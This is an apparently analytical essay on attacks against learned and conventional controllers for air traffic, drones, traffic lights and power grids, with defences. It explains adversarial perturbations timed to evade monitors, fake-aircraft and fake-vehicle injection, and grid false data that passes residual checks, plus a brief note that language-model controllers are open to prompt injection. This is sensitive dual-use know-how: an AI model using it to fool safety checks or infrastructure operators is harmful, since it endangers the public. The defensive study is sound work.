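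Interrogation is a good defence against an aircraft that exists only in ADS-B messages. The system might show the aircraft at a distance without checking it, but would interrogate it as it approached and get no reply. The defence fails if the attacker also forges the replies, as Longo and colleagues did with certified TCAS equipment in the laboratory.

Comparing ADS-B positions with timed replies should also catch many cases of GPS spoofing. If one transmitter gives two aircraft the same false position, ADS-B will show them in the same place, while the timed reply will show that they are, say, 20 kilometres apart. A sideways error is harder to detect. If an aircraft 20 kilometres away reports a position three kilometres to one side of its true one, the two distances differ by only about 220 metres. The direction is wrong by about 8.5 degrees, so whether the system notices depends on how accurately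 its antenna measures direction and how much disagreement it tolerates. A sideways error matters more for the turns that ACAS Xu orders than for climbs and descents.

Altitude gets less protection because, as with TCAS, it comes from the other aircraft's own report.

Bad ADS-B data has already caused false instructions without any attacker. ICAO describes false alerts on aircraft whose TCAS used hybrid surveillance, which occurred when the system switched from listening to interrogating. Jumps in the other aircraft's ADS-B position had sometimes entered the calculation that decides whether it is a threat. The design was supposed to keep unchecked positions out of that calculation, so the fault shows that a check may not work as described. Manufacturers have since produced a fix.

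Researchers are still working out how much of an ADS-B report a receiver can check. One project report published by the FAA describes flight tests of ACAS Xr, another system in the ACAS X family, that considered a "malicious actor". The project aimed to sort position, altitude, speed and direction, and the claimed accuracy of each, by whether the system can verify them fully, partly or not at all. Another FAA project combines ADS-B with radar on the drone and on the ground, and continuously compares the sensors' data.

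## Learned controllers for aircraft separation and traffic lights under attack

The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table of answers, so testers can check the networks against the table. Researchers train other learned controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the software directs simulated traffic, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts its choices to earn more reward. This can work in situations too complicated to tabulate, but testers then have no reference answers to check against.

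### How a controller learns to keep aircraft apart

In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a controller to steer one aircraft through a busy block of airspace. At each step, the controller receives the aircraft's position, speed, heading and flight level, similar data on the three nearest aircraft, and the position of the waypoint its aircraft has to reach. It then chooses one of 27 orders, each combining a turn (5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or none), a speed change (50 knots faster, 50 knots slower or none) and a level change (up one, down one or none).

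The controller earns one point for reaching the waypoint. It loses half a point for each step it spends within 10 kilometres of another aircraft at the same level, and a full point for each step within 200 metres. It also loses points for taking time, for being far from the waypoint and for leaving the sector. Training looks for the policy π, a rule that turns observations into orders, that maximises

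E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the order, R is the number of points, and γ is 0.99. The factor γ makes later points count for less. A penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value, which is still enough to make a small early turn worthwhile.

Li and colleagues let the aircraft break the separation minimum during training and rely on penalties to discourage it. The trained controller therefore strongly tends to keep aircraft 10 kilometres apart, but nothing in the policy prevents them from coming closer. In the densest simulated traffic, it succeeded in 94.1% of runs and failed in about 6%, even without an attacker. It had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions there than the next-best learned method.

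### How near these controllers are to live traffic

No learned controller appears to be in use for separating airliners. Li and colleagues write that such methods still need extensive technical and safety validation. Wing and colleagues noted that US regulations are another obstacle.

Project Bluebird is a British partnership between NATS (the country's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It set out to train AI agents in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace, and then test them in live trials. The safest kind of live trial is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives real data and chooses orders that nobody sends to a pilot. A shadow trial would show how the agent handles ordinary errors in the data, and perhaps some spoofed positions. It would show less about the consequences of the agent's orders, because pilots would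 be following a human controller's instead.

Researchers have also connected language models to air traffic simulators, where the model reads a text description of the traffic and issues commands to the simulated aircraft. Its main attraction is that it can explain its commands in words, which would help a human supervisor. However, an explanation based on a false aircraft position may sound as convincing as one based on the true position. Because it reads text, the model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike a small network that accepts only numbers. In prompt injection, an attacker sends a message that looks like data but contains instructions the model might follow.

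### Attacking at a few well-chosen moments

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first study of adversarial attacks on a learned air traffic controller. In their two-dimensional simulator, the controller directs one aircraft while the others keep a fixed heading and speed. It has nine possible orders, which tell the aircraft to turn, change speed, do both or do neither.

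The controller has one network that scores each order for progress towards the destination and another that scores it for safety. The software discards orders with a below-average safety score, then picks the remaining order with the highest combined score. In 500 test runs with ten other aircraft, it collided in 2.0%, compared with 15.0% for an ordinary network with a single score. Its conflict rate was 1.02%, which is presumably a share of time steps rather than of runs, because it is lower than the collision rate.

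The attacker alters the 20 numbers that the networks receive. These describe the three nearest aircraft, the controlled aircraft and its destination. The altered input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where J measures how far the network is from its original choice and ∇J shows how each input affects J. The attacker moves every number by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever pushes the network further from that choice.

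Small changes to many inputs can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller's chosen order scores 0.2 points higher than the next best, and that each of the 20 inputs affects this gap with a weight of 0.5. Moving every input by 0.03 in the worst direction changes the gap by 20 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.3, enough to reverse the choice. If the 20 errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.07. A controller can therefore work well despite sensor noise and still fail under deliberate errors of the same size.

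Wang and colleagues also converted the scores into probabilities and attacked only when the gap between the probabilities of the best and worst orders was large. The gap is small in open sky, where almost any order is safe, and grows near another aircraft. With ε at 0.03, attacking a quarter of the steps caused as many collisions as attacking all of them. For conflicts and two measures of delay, attacking a tenth of the steps was enough to match the full attack.

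Wang and colleagues plot the collision rates under attack but don't state them, so readers can only estimate how far they rose above 2.0%. The finding about timing is still useful, because a monitor that looks for a long run of odd data could miss an attack limited to the few steps that matter most.

Attacks on the progress network also caused more collisions, although they weren't designed to. They made the aircraft wander, and the longer flight gave it more chances to hit something. False data that only sent aircraft on detours could have a similar effect in real airspace.

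Wang and colleagues found that the best controller was the easiest to attack. This may be due more to the attack than to the controller, because the attacker used the controller's own safety scores to choose when to attack, and the best controller had the most accurate scores. An outsider who couldn't read those scores wouldn't have that advantage. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the scores private, even if they show them to the people supervising the system.

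### Training drones on falsified observations

Two papers from Cranfield University that first appeared in June 2025 describe attempts to make learned controllers more resistant to attack. They use similar simulations, in which a drone flies to a destination past moving obstacles that represent other drones and gets their positions from ADS-B. The controller sets how strongly the destination attracts the drone and how strongly obstacles deflect it, and a separate formula turns these settings into a smooth path.

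Both start with the same kind of robust training. A second network, the adversary, learns to choose harmful actions while the controller learns to choose good ones. The drone carries out a mixture of the two,

a = (1 − α) · a(controller) + α · a(adversary),

so with α at 0.1 the adversary supplies a tenth of each action. The controller has to learn a policy that still works when something keeps pushing the drone off course. A higher α makes training harsher, but it also lowers the reward the controller ends up with.

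#### Switching between policies

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained four robust policies, with α from 0.1 to 0.4, and kept the ordinary policy as a fifth. The policy trained at α = 0.3 usually performed best under attack, but the one trained at 0.2 did better at one medium attack strength. Panda and Guo therefore built a selector that switches among the five.

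The selector works like a gambler choosing between slot machines whose odds keep changing:

1. For each policy, it keeps a tally of successes and failures.
2. It draws a random number for each policy from a probability distribution based on that policy's tally, then uses the policy with the highest number. A policy with few results has a wide distribution, so it still gets tried sometimes.
3. It records the result and multiplies the old tallies by 0.8, so that a result from ten rounds ago counts for only about 11% of its original weight.

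A policy is more likely to score a success if the attack changed its estimates of future reward less than it changed the other policies' estimates.

The main attacker in this study needs the policy network itself or a good imitation of it. Panda and Guo suggest that an attacker could build the imitation by recording unencrypted ADS-B broadcasts, though they don't demonstrate this step. The attacker uses 50 rounds of small adjustments to find a harmful change to the drone's observations. Against this attack, the selector produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training alone and about 10% more than another robust method. In a separate test, the attacker needed no knowledge of the network and only shifted the drone's reported position by roughly 3% of its safety radius. The drone with the selector stayed closest to its intended path.

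These gains are modest, and they compare one defence with another. The share of lost safety that a defence recovers is (A − D)/(A − B), where B is the conflict rate before the attack, A is the rate under attack without the defence, and D is the rate under attack with it. If an attack raised the conflict rate from 2% to 12% and the defence brought it down to 4%, the defence recovered 80% of the loss. Panda and Guo chart the number of conflicts under attack for each method, but their headline figures don't include a rate from before the attack, so they don't show how close the defended drone came to normal safety.

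The selector would also be harder to use in flight than in a simulator. It scores each policy by comparing reward estimates for true and falsified observations, but a drone under attack has only the falsified ones. Engineers could substitute estimates recorded on flights without an attack, but then a change in weather or traffic might look like an attack.

Panda and Guo call their method "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, and offer a proof. As written, the theorem implies that the expected reward would grow without limit, because its rate of increase never fades to zero. That can't be right, since the reward in this simulator has a maximum. A weaker, more believable claim is that the selector improves as it learns which of its five policies suits the current attack, then levels off.

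#### Making the attacks gradually stronger

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a single policy in stages of increasing difficulty, a method called curriculum training. They started with the robust policy trained at an α of 0.1 and falsified its observations slightly more at each stage.

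At each stage, they tried to stop the policy from forgetting what it had learned. They used the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the reward the network predicted and the estimate it makes one step later, after receiving the reward r. If the network predicts 10 points, then receives 1 and expects 7 more, the error is about −2. The training kept the spread of these errors similar from one stage to the next. Attacks can falsify data in many ways, but they all do their damage by upsetting the network's estimates, so Panda and colleagues hoped that keeping the errors steady would also help against attacks the policy had never met.

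Panda and colleagues used a network's own gradients to falsify observations during training, but tested the policies with simulated GNSS spoofing. The first spoofer added a constant error to the drone's position and needed no access to the network. Against it, the curriculum-trained policy reached its destination in 99% to 100% of flights, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust policies. The second spoofer used the obstacles' locations to make the drone appear further from them than it was. Most policies still reached the destination, but the curriculum-trained one took up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

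The near-perfect result is limited evidence of safety, because a flight counted as successful if the drone arrived within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues warn that this doesn't measure collisions or conflicts. A drone could pass dangerously close to another aircraft and still succeed. The reward isn't clear evidence of safety either, because its collision penalty, as printed, gets smaller as the drone moves closer to the centre of an obstacle, although that may be a misprint. The second spoofing test provides better evidence, because the curriculum-trained policy had the smallest gap between the clearance the drone perceived and its true clearance.

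Panda and colleagues also chose the final policy from several training stages based on its performance in the deconfliction evaluation. If that evaluation included the spoofing tests, the attacks weren't entirely new to the method, and the results may slightly overstate how well it works. The difference between 24% and 99% is far too large for this selection alone to explain.

The ordinary policy, which had no defence, did better against constant spoofing than several policies trained to be robust. Training a controller to resist one kind of falsification can evidently make it worse at handling another. Developers who call a controller "robust" should therefore say which attacks they tested it against.

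Panda and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an unfamiliar attack can reduce performance. The bound depends on how far the attack moves the temporal-difference errors from those of the last training stage. That distance is known only after the attack has been run, so the bound can explain why the policy withstood a particular kind of spoofing but can't guarantee that it will withstand the next one.

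### Fake vehicles at a traffic light

Attacks on traffic lights are easier to study because the attacker's options are simpler and the harm is easy to measure in seconds. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, tested a learned controller on a simulation of a junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller chooses which directions get a green light. Its only inputs are the number of vehicles waiting in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle in each lane has waited, both of which come from messages sent by vehicles.

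The attacker is on one of the four roads leading to the junction and can only add fake vehicles to that road's two lanes. They can't see the other queues or inspect the controller, but they can see which lights are green. The attacker trains an imitation of the controller by watching the lights for two simulated sessions, then uses it to decide how many fake vehicles to add. The imitation predicted 79% of the real controller's choices, compared with 99% for an imitation trained on the queues in all directions.

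The average wait was 5.3 seconds before the attack. Ten fake vehicles per lane added 10.1 seconds, and twenty added 21.9.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average wait, 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one road | One road's queues and the lights | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitation, all roads | Every queue and the lights | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
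| Always report the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Report random extra vehicles | Nothing | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

Always claiming the longest allowed queue did at least as much harm as attacks that drew on a view of the other roads or an imitation of the controller. This makes sense because the attacker can only add vehicles, and more fake vehicles attract more green time. Access to the controller's own network hardly helped. In a separate comparison with ten fake vehicles per lane, an attacker with that access raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for one using the imitation.

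Random reports did less harm, perhaps only because they contained fewer fake vehicles. If the random rule chose evenly between zero and the limit, a limit of 20 would produce 10 fake vehicles on average. The random rule's result at that limit, 16.2 seconds, is close to the 17.5 seconds caused by reporting 10 every time.

The attack delayed other drivers much more than it helped the attacker. With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other roads. The attacker's road received 66% of the green time, up from 46%. Because a driver would save only half a second on average, a more plausible attacker is someone who wants to cause disruption.

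The controller in the table was also unusually easy to disrupt. When Saleh and colleagues trained five more the same way, ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with a range of 10.0 to 13.3. For a controller of this type, 6 or 7 seconds is therefore a better estimate of the added delay than 10. The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier.

Digital signatures on the messages wouldn't necessarily stop this, because Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker has either taken over a device that reports the whole road's queue or obtained several valid vehicle identities. They don't claim that one authenticated car could pose as 20.

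The worst this attack can do directly is cause delay, because none of the controller's eight combinations of green lights sends crossing traffic into the junction at once. By contrast, designers can't remove the dangerous orders from an aircraft controller in advance, because a left turn might be safe in one situation and cause a collision in another.

### Would hand-written rules do better?

None of these studies gave the same false data to a hand-written adaptive controller. Saleh and colleagues tested a fixed timetable, which can't be misled by false vehicle reports because it ignores all of them. Its average wait was 38.9 seconds, longer than the learned controller's 27.2 seconds under the stronger attack. On these numbers, a city would be better off with the learned controller even under constant attack. The learned controller's advantage may partly reflect a poor timetable, since 38.9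 seconds is more than seven times the learned controller's normal wait.

Switching the junction to that timetable as a defence whenever the reports looked suspicious would raise the average wait to 38.9 seconds. An attacker could then do more harm by deliberately triggering the switch than by avoiding detection.

The fairer comparison is with a rule that uses the same reports, such as one that gives the green light to the longest queue. Suppose 5 vehicles are waiting on the north road and 12 on the east road, so the east road should go first. If an attacker reports 20 fake vehicles on the north road, the north count becomes 25 against 12, and the north road gets the green light. The 5 real vehicles leave, but the 20 fake ones stay in the count, so the east road gets no green light until its queue passes 20. This rule could easily do worse than the learned controller.

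An engineer could improve it by setting a maximum waiting time for each road and having it discount queue readings that don't fall during a long green light. But both additions would work just as well around a learned controller. An attacker could respond by faking fewer vehicles or making the fake ones appear to leave, which would be harder to detect but also less disruptive.

Hand-written rules offer little protection against invented traffic. Saleh and colleagues list an earlier attack, published by Huang and colleagues in 2021, that sent falsified vehicle reports to a signal controller that doesn't use reinforcement learning. In aviation, TCAS follows hand-written rules, and in the laboratory it issued instructions about aircraft that didn't exist.

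Compared with learned controllers, standard geometric methods probably do better against the small changes that Wang and colleagues studied. Their answers change only near known limits, where engineers can add a margin. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by running one in the same simulators with the same altered observations.

### From the simulator to real traffic

Many of these attacks change the data in ways that would be difficult or impossible with radio signals. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can alter the destination, which would normally come from the flight plan. The attacker can also alter the aircraft's speed separately from the two components of its velocity, even though those components determine the speed. A simple consistency check could catch a large mismatch between them.

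In the drone simulations, the controller receives the positions of the destination, g, and the nearest obstacle, o, relative to the drone's own position, p. These inputs are g − p and o − p. If GNSS spoofing adds an error b to p, they become g − p − b and o − p − b, so both shift by the same amount in the same direction. An attacker who edits the observations directly can move one left and the other right, which spoofing the drone's GNSS alone can't do. Also forging the obstacle's ADS-B broadcasts could have this effect, but that attack is more complicated.

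In the traffic-light study, an attacker who had access to the controller's network but could only add fake vehicles, ten per lane, increased the average wait by about 12 seconds. When Saleh and colleagues let the attacker change any number in either direction, the increase was about 51 seconds, more than four times as large. That ratio comes from one junction and won't carry over to aircraft, but results from unrestricted attacks probably overstate what a radio attacker could achieve with changes of the same size.

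A real attacker might not keep the changes small. The controllers built by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues receive data on only the three nearest aircraft. If an attacker added three fake aircraft closer than any real one, the real ones would disappear from the controller's input. The controller could then steer away from the fakes and into a real aircraft it had no data about. The attacker would only need to know how many aircraft the network takes into account. In the drone simulations, the input describes one obstacle, so a single fake one might be enough. None of the four aircraft and drone studies tests this kind of attack.

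The limit on nearby aircraft can reduce collisions. Wang and colleagues found that, with ten other aircraft present, a controller given only the three nearest had collisions in 2.0% of runs, while a similar one given all ten had them in 11.8%. Designers could keep that benefit by ranking aircraft by danger instead of distance, or by giving priority to those that radar has confirmed. Ranking by danger alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can make an invented aircraft look dangerous too.

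The simulators also leave out the protections that real aircraft have: a human controller watching radar, a pilot who can question a strange order, and TCAS. They have no simple monitor that can overrule the learned controller, either. A simulated collision therefore corresponds to a failure of one layer, which the others might catch. How much the other layers would reduce the risk depends on whether they use the same false data.

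The simulated problem is also too easy because the surrounding aircraft follow fixed paths or set patterns and never react to the controlled one. In real traffic, one unnecessary turn could force a second aircraft to turn, and if both had learned controllers, each could be responding to a manoeuvre the attacker had caused. Panda and Guo leave flights with several learned drones to future work. Saleh and colleagues do the same for networks of junctions, where false queues at one light might cause real queues at the next.

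## Power grids and false measurements that pass the error check

The traffic controller in Cologne had only one source for its queue lengths, so it had nothing to check them against. Grid operators can check their data because they install more meters than they strictly need, and their software compares the readings to find faulty ones. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who changes the readings of the right meters together can get false data past this check.

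### How operators work out the state of a grid

Meters around the grid report voltages and power flows to a control centre, each with a small error. Software uses the readings to estimate the grid's state x, a list of numbers from which it can calculate every flow. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues used, x contains the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Power flows between two buses when their angles differ. The readings z depend on the state through

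z = Hx + e,

where e is the meters' errors and the matrix H describes how the lines connect and how easily each one carries power.

The software picks the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings. It usually minimises the squared differences between the actual readings and those that x̂ predicts, with more weight on more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W holds the weights. The part of the readings that the estimate can't explain, z − Hx̂, is the residual. Honest meters nearly agree, so they leave a small one. If its overall size ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software assumes that some readings are bad. A common response is to remove the reading that fits worst and estimate again. Engineers set τ so that ordinary noise rarely exceeds it, perhaps 1% of the time.

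Operators use the estimate to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and to decide whether to change each plant's power output. If the estimate is wrong, they may respond to a nonexistent problem or miss a real one.

### Changing several meters together

Suppose the state is a single quantity with a true value of 10, and the meters are equally accurate and free of noise. The best-fitting estimate is then the average of the readings.

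| Readings | Average | Residuals | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 10 | 11.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 11.5 |
| 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0 | 13 |
| 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 10 |
| 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 13 |

Suppose two meters measure a quantity whose true value is 10. If an attacker changes one reading to 13, the estimate rises to 11.5, and the operator can tell from the residual that the readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the attacker changes both to 13, the residual vanishes and the operator sees a consistent 13. A third meter lets the operator recover from one false reading, because the median is still 10. But if two of the three are changed to 13, the accurate meter fits worst, and software that removes the worst-fitting reading will delete it.

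Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in a grid with any number of meters. Let the attacker add a list of false amounts a to the readings, and choose a = Hc for some list of errors c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

so the estimated state moves by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. If the honest readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the two-meter example, c is 3 and Hc adds 3 to both readings.

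In a real grid, false readings have to be physically consistent to pass the error check. Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the 60 to 70, they also have to change the 40 to 30 so that the flows still balance. They then have to change the reading of every other meter that would show the difference, such as those at the far ends of the two lines.

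An attacker may need to change only a few meters, because each one measures only its own part of the grid. In a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one chosen part of the state usually required changing only 10 meters. Introducing an undetected error without choosing where took as few as 4 in the grids that Liu and colleagues tested. Those 4 have to be specific meters, and an attacker limited to a random selection needed roughly 30% to 70% of all the meters for a reasonable chance of success.

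The attacker also has to know H and change the readings before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements, since power companies usually keep the details of their grids secret, but they point out that some of the information is available elsewhere. Their model is a linear approximation of how power flows, so an attack built on it would leave some residual in a more exact model. The simulations stop once the false data has passed the check, so they don't show what operators would do next or whether anyone would lose power.

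Learned detectors can catch some of the false data that the residual check misses, but an attacker can disguise the data further to fool them too. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) used a varied pool of neural networks, which makes it harder to find one disguise that fools them all. In simulations, the pool detected disguised attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Adding physical changes to the grid raised this above 99%, because the changes alter the measurement matrix H, and false data built from the old H usually leaves a residual. False alarms also matter, because a check that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, and even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three a day.

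### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known case of operators misled by false readings comes from a uranium enrichment plant rather than a power grid. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, had infected control equipment at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, probably doing substantial damage, while showing operators a loop of normal readings that gave them little reason to suspect sabotage.

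Replayed readings would also pass a residual check. They came from a real state of the plant, so they agree with one another as well as they did when first recorded. In the notation above, replacing today's readings with yesterday's adds H(x_yesterday − x_today) plus ordinary noise, which is almost exactly the form Hc. An attacker who replays everything therefore doesn't need to know H, but must control every reading the check uses.

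Replaying old readings is much easier in one plant than across a grid, where the meters are spread over a region and neighbouring operators measure the power crossing their borders. Demand also changes through the day, so an old recording may not match what is expected at that hour. But an attacker could still replay the readings of a single substation if its connections to the rest of the grid looked much the same as when the recording was made.

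### How many sensors can be false

The residual check only tests for disagreement. Correcting the estimate is harder because it also requires working out which readings are false. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found exactly when this is possible for a system whose state follows a known linear rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t). In their model, an attacker picks q sensors and can change their readings by any amount but can't switch to others, and the remaining sensors have no noise.

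Take two possible states that differ by d. After t steps they differ by Aᵗd, and a sensor can help to tell them apart only if this difference affects its reading at some point. Let s(d) be the number of sensors that it affects. The true state is recoverable, whichever q sensors the attacker picks, if and only if

s(d) > 2q for every d except zero.

Suppose that only four sensors can show whether a line is overloaded. The line is overloaded, but an attacker makes two of them report that it isn't, so the operator has two readings on each side. The same four readings would appear if the line were fine and the attacker had falsified the other two. No calculation can tell these cases apart because the data is identical, but a fifth sensor would break the tie.

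An operator can therefore never be sure of recovering the state once half or more of the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate any smaller number, so a system with 35 sensors would normally tolerate 17 false ones. But a grid's structure can make it an exception.

In the paper's simulated grid, which had 14 buses and 35 sensors, one false sensor was enough to make the full state unrecoverable. That sensor measured the rotor angle of a generator, while the other 34 measured power, which depends only on the differences between angles. If all the angles shifted equally, only the angle sensor would detect it. This particular error would do little harm, since the power flows would be unchanged. With that sensor protected, the method recovered the state every time when up to 4 sensors were false, and more than 90% of the time with up to 12, but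 the false sensors were chosen at random, which a deliberate attacker wouldn't do.

The 10 meters in the 300-bus grid show the difference between detecting false readings and recovering the true ones. If a particular error affects only those 10 meters, an attacker who falsifies all of them leaves no residual. Falsifying only 5 leaves a residual, but operators can't tell from a single set of readings which 5 are false. They can at least send someone to check the meters, or run the grid more cautiously until they know.

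Searching for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take far too long in a large system. Fawzi and colleagues therefore used a faster method that minimises the sum of the sizes of the discrepancies instead of the sum of their squares. For a single quantity, this gives the median rather than the average, so it still works when one reading out of three is far off.

This limit applies to every controller that relies on the sensors, whether an engineer wrote it or a computer learned it. If two states produce the same readings, the controller cannot distinguish them. Fawzi and colleagues also proved a converse, that if some controller can bring the system under control fast enough despite q false sensors, the state must be recoverable despite them.

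The qualifier "fast enough" is needed because some systems settle down without control. If a disturbance halves at every step, a controller can ignore its sensors and still work well, just as a traffic light on a fixed timetable is unaffected by fake vehicles. Knowledge from outside the sensors can also help, such as knowing that demand almost never doubles in a minute, but it only rules out implausible states.

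### Learned controllers with false readings

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller for a simulated local power grid with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Every hour, it adjusts equipment such as batteries and voltage regulators to keep each bus within 5% of its normal voltage. The attacker knows the controller's network completely and can change each voltage reading by up to 10% of normal. A bus whose voltage is 6% too high could therefore appear to be 4% too low, and the controller might raise the voltage further.

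Without an attack, the ordinary controller had 650 voltage violations over 50 simulated days. Chung and Zhang tried one attack that calculates its changes in a single step and another that refines them over 20 steps. They also trained two new controllers, each on data altered by one of the attacks.

| Controller | Violations, single-step attack | Violations, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 5,437 |
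| Trained on the single-step attack | 0 | 257 |
| Trained on the 20-step attack | 0 | 0 |

The controller's reward was a poor measure of safety. The single-step attack reduced the reward more than the 20-step attack did, but caused far fewer violations.

The controller could avoid violations without recovering the true voltages, so zero violations is consistent with the limit on false sensors. It may have learned settings that keep the network safe over a wide range of conditions. Those settings would work as long as real conditions stayed within that range. The tests used only three basic patterns of demand, scaled up or down by as much as 20%, and the same kinds of attack, at the same strength, as the training.

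The attack may also be unrealistic because it doesn't require the false voltages to agree with one another or with the power flows. A residual check placed before the controller might catch many of them. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) says that methods that easily fool image classifiers may fail against learned detectors of false data in power systems, because the altered data must also obey physical laws. An attacker who has to satisfy those laws has fewer options, so the 5,437 violations are probably closer to a worst case than to a realistic estimate.

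Systems that only predict trouble can fail in the same way. In *QSTAformer*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether voltages in a simulated 39-bus grid would recover in the seconds after a fault. It was about 99.9% accurate on unaltered data. Under attacks that changed the voltage readings slightly, its accuracy fell to around 20% in one case and collapsed completely in others. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the attacks were steering the model to the wrong answer. After training on altered data, the model averaged about 95% accuracy under attack, but it was still wrong roughly once in 22 predictions, and an attacker could look for those cases.

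A learned controller can also hand over to a conventional optimiser when its predictions are uncertain. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained several networks to estimate the results of each action and treated disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. The optimiser took control when the disagreement was too large. At one setting, this happened in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the extra constraint violations, measured by their cost, in the critical cases. At a less cautious setting, it happened in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88%. The episodes were meant to be unusual, so the optimiser would presumably take over less often in everyday operation, but the controller relies heavily on it in difficult conditions.

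Disagreement between the networks also tended to rise when Zhang falsified sensor data. But this disagreement only measures how unfamiliar the data is, so it could miss a replay of yesterday's normal readings. Handing over to an optimiser won't help much either if it uses the same false readings. The source of the data can matter more than the method of checking it. In a simulation in Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a safety check that relied on the same falsified data as an AI agent approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% for a check that also used independent meters.

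### How close learned control is to real grids

All of these experiments took place in simulation. The papers describe no learned controller running a live grid, though some utilities may use one. Researchers who study rerouting power often train their controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator built for this purpose. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of this work, calls the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids a significant challenge. In the survey's own experiments on a 14-bus grid, the controllers struggled when an adversary interfered.

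An AI assistant that advises human dispatchers may be the nearer prospect. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), a paper from an EU-funded project, describes one for congestion, which occurs when a line has to carry more power than it safely can. The assistant recommends an action, such as changing how lines connect at a substation, and shows the predicted effect and its confidence. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action.

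Tjhay and colleagues test such an assistant by falsifying its inputs while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. They limit deliberate changes to 10% because, according to an earlier study, state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. If that is right, the same errors could reach the dispatcher's ordinary displays and any power-flow calculation used to check the recommendation.

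## Detecting and authenticating aircraft position reports

Air traffic control can check an aircraft's ADS-B position report before a human or software controller acts on it, much as grid operators use spare meters to check readings against each other. Ground stations can measure where the signal came from, and machine-learning detectors can look for tracks that don't behave like normal flights. Cryptographic signatures could also show who sent a message, but aircraft don't send them yet.

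### Radar and arrival times

An ADS-B position and a radar position never match exactly. If a radar updates every 10 seconds, a jet flying at 480 knots moves 1.3 nautical miles between updates, so software has to predict where the aircraft is now. Radar also becomes less precise with distance. An error of 0.1 degrees in direction shifts the measured position by about 0.17 nautical miles at a range of 100 nautical miles. The software therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and it won't flag a false position within that tolerance.

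In ICAO's *Deployment of the ADS-B Ground Station Network* (2026), Saudi Arabia, which is adding ADS-B as a second layer of surveillance, recommends regularly comparing ADS-B data with radar or multilateration. Occasional comparisons would find a faulty ground station, but a ten-minute attack could start and end between two of them. To catch it, software has to check every aircraft's reported position continuously against other sensors, which requires overlapping coverage. Japan has 21 en-route radars and four areas of multilateration, with an ADS-B receiver at every multilateration station, according to ICAO's *ADS-B Quality Performance Monitoring*.

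Multilateration, which locates a transmitter from the arrival times of its signal, needs only three receivers if the software takes the altitude from the message. Two can't locate the transmitter, but they can still test the reported position p̂. The software raises an alarm if

| (t₁ − t₂) − (|p̂ − r₁| − |p̂ − r₂|)/c | > τ,

where t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times, r₁ and r₂ are the receivers' positions, c is the speed of light and τ is the threshold.

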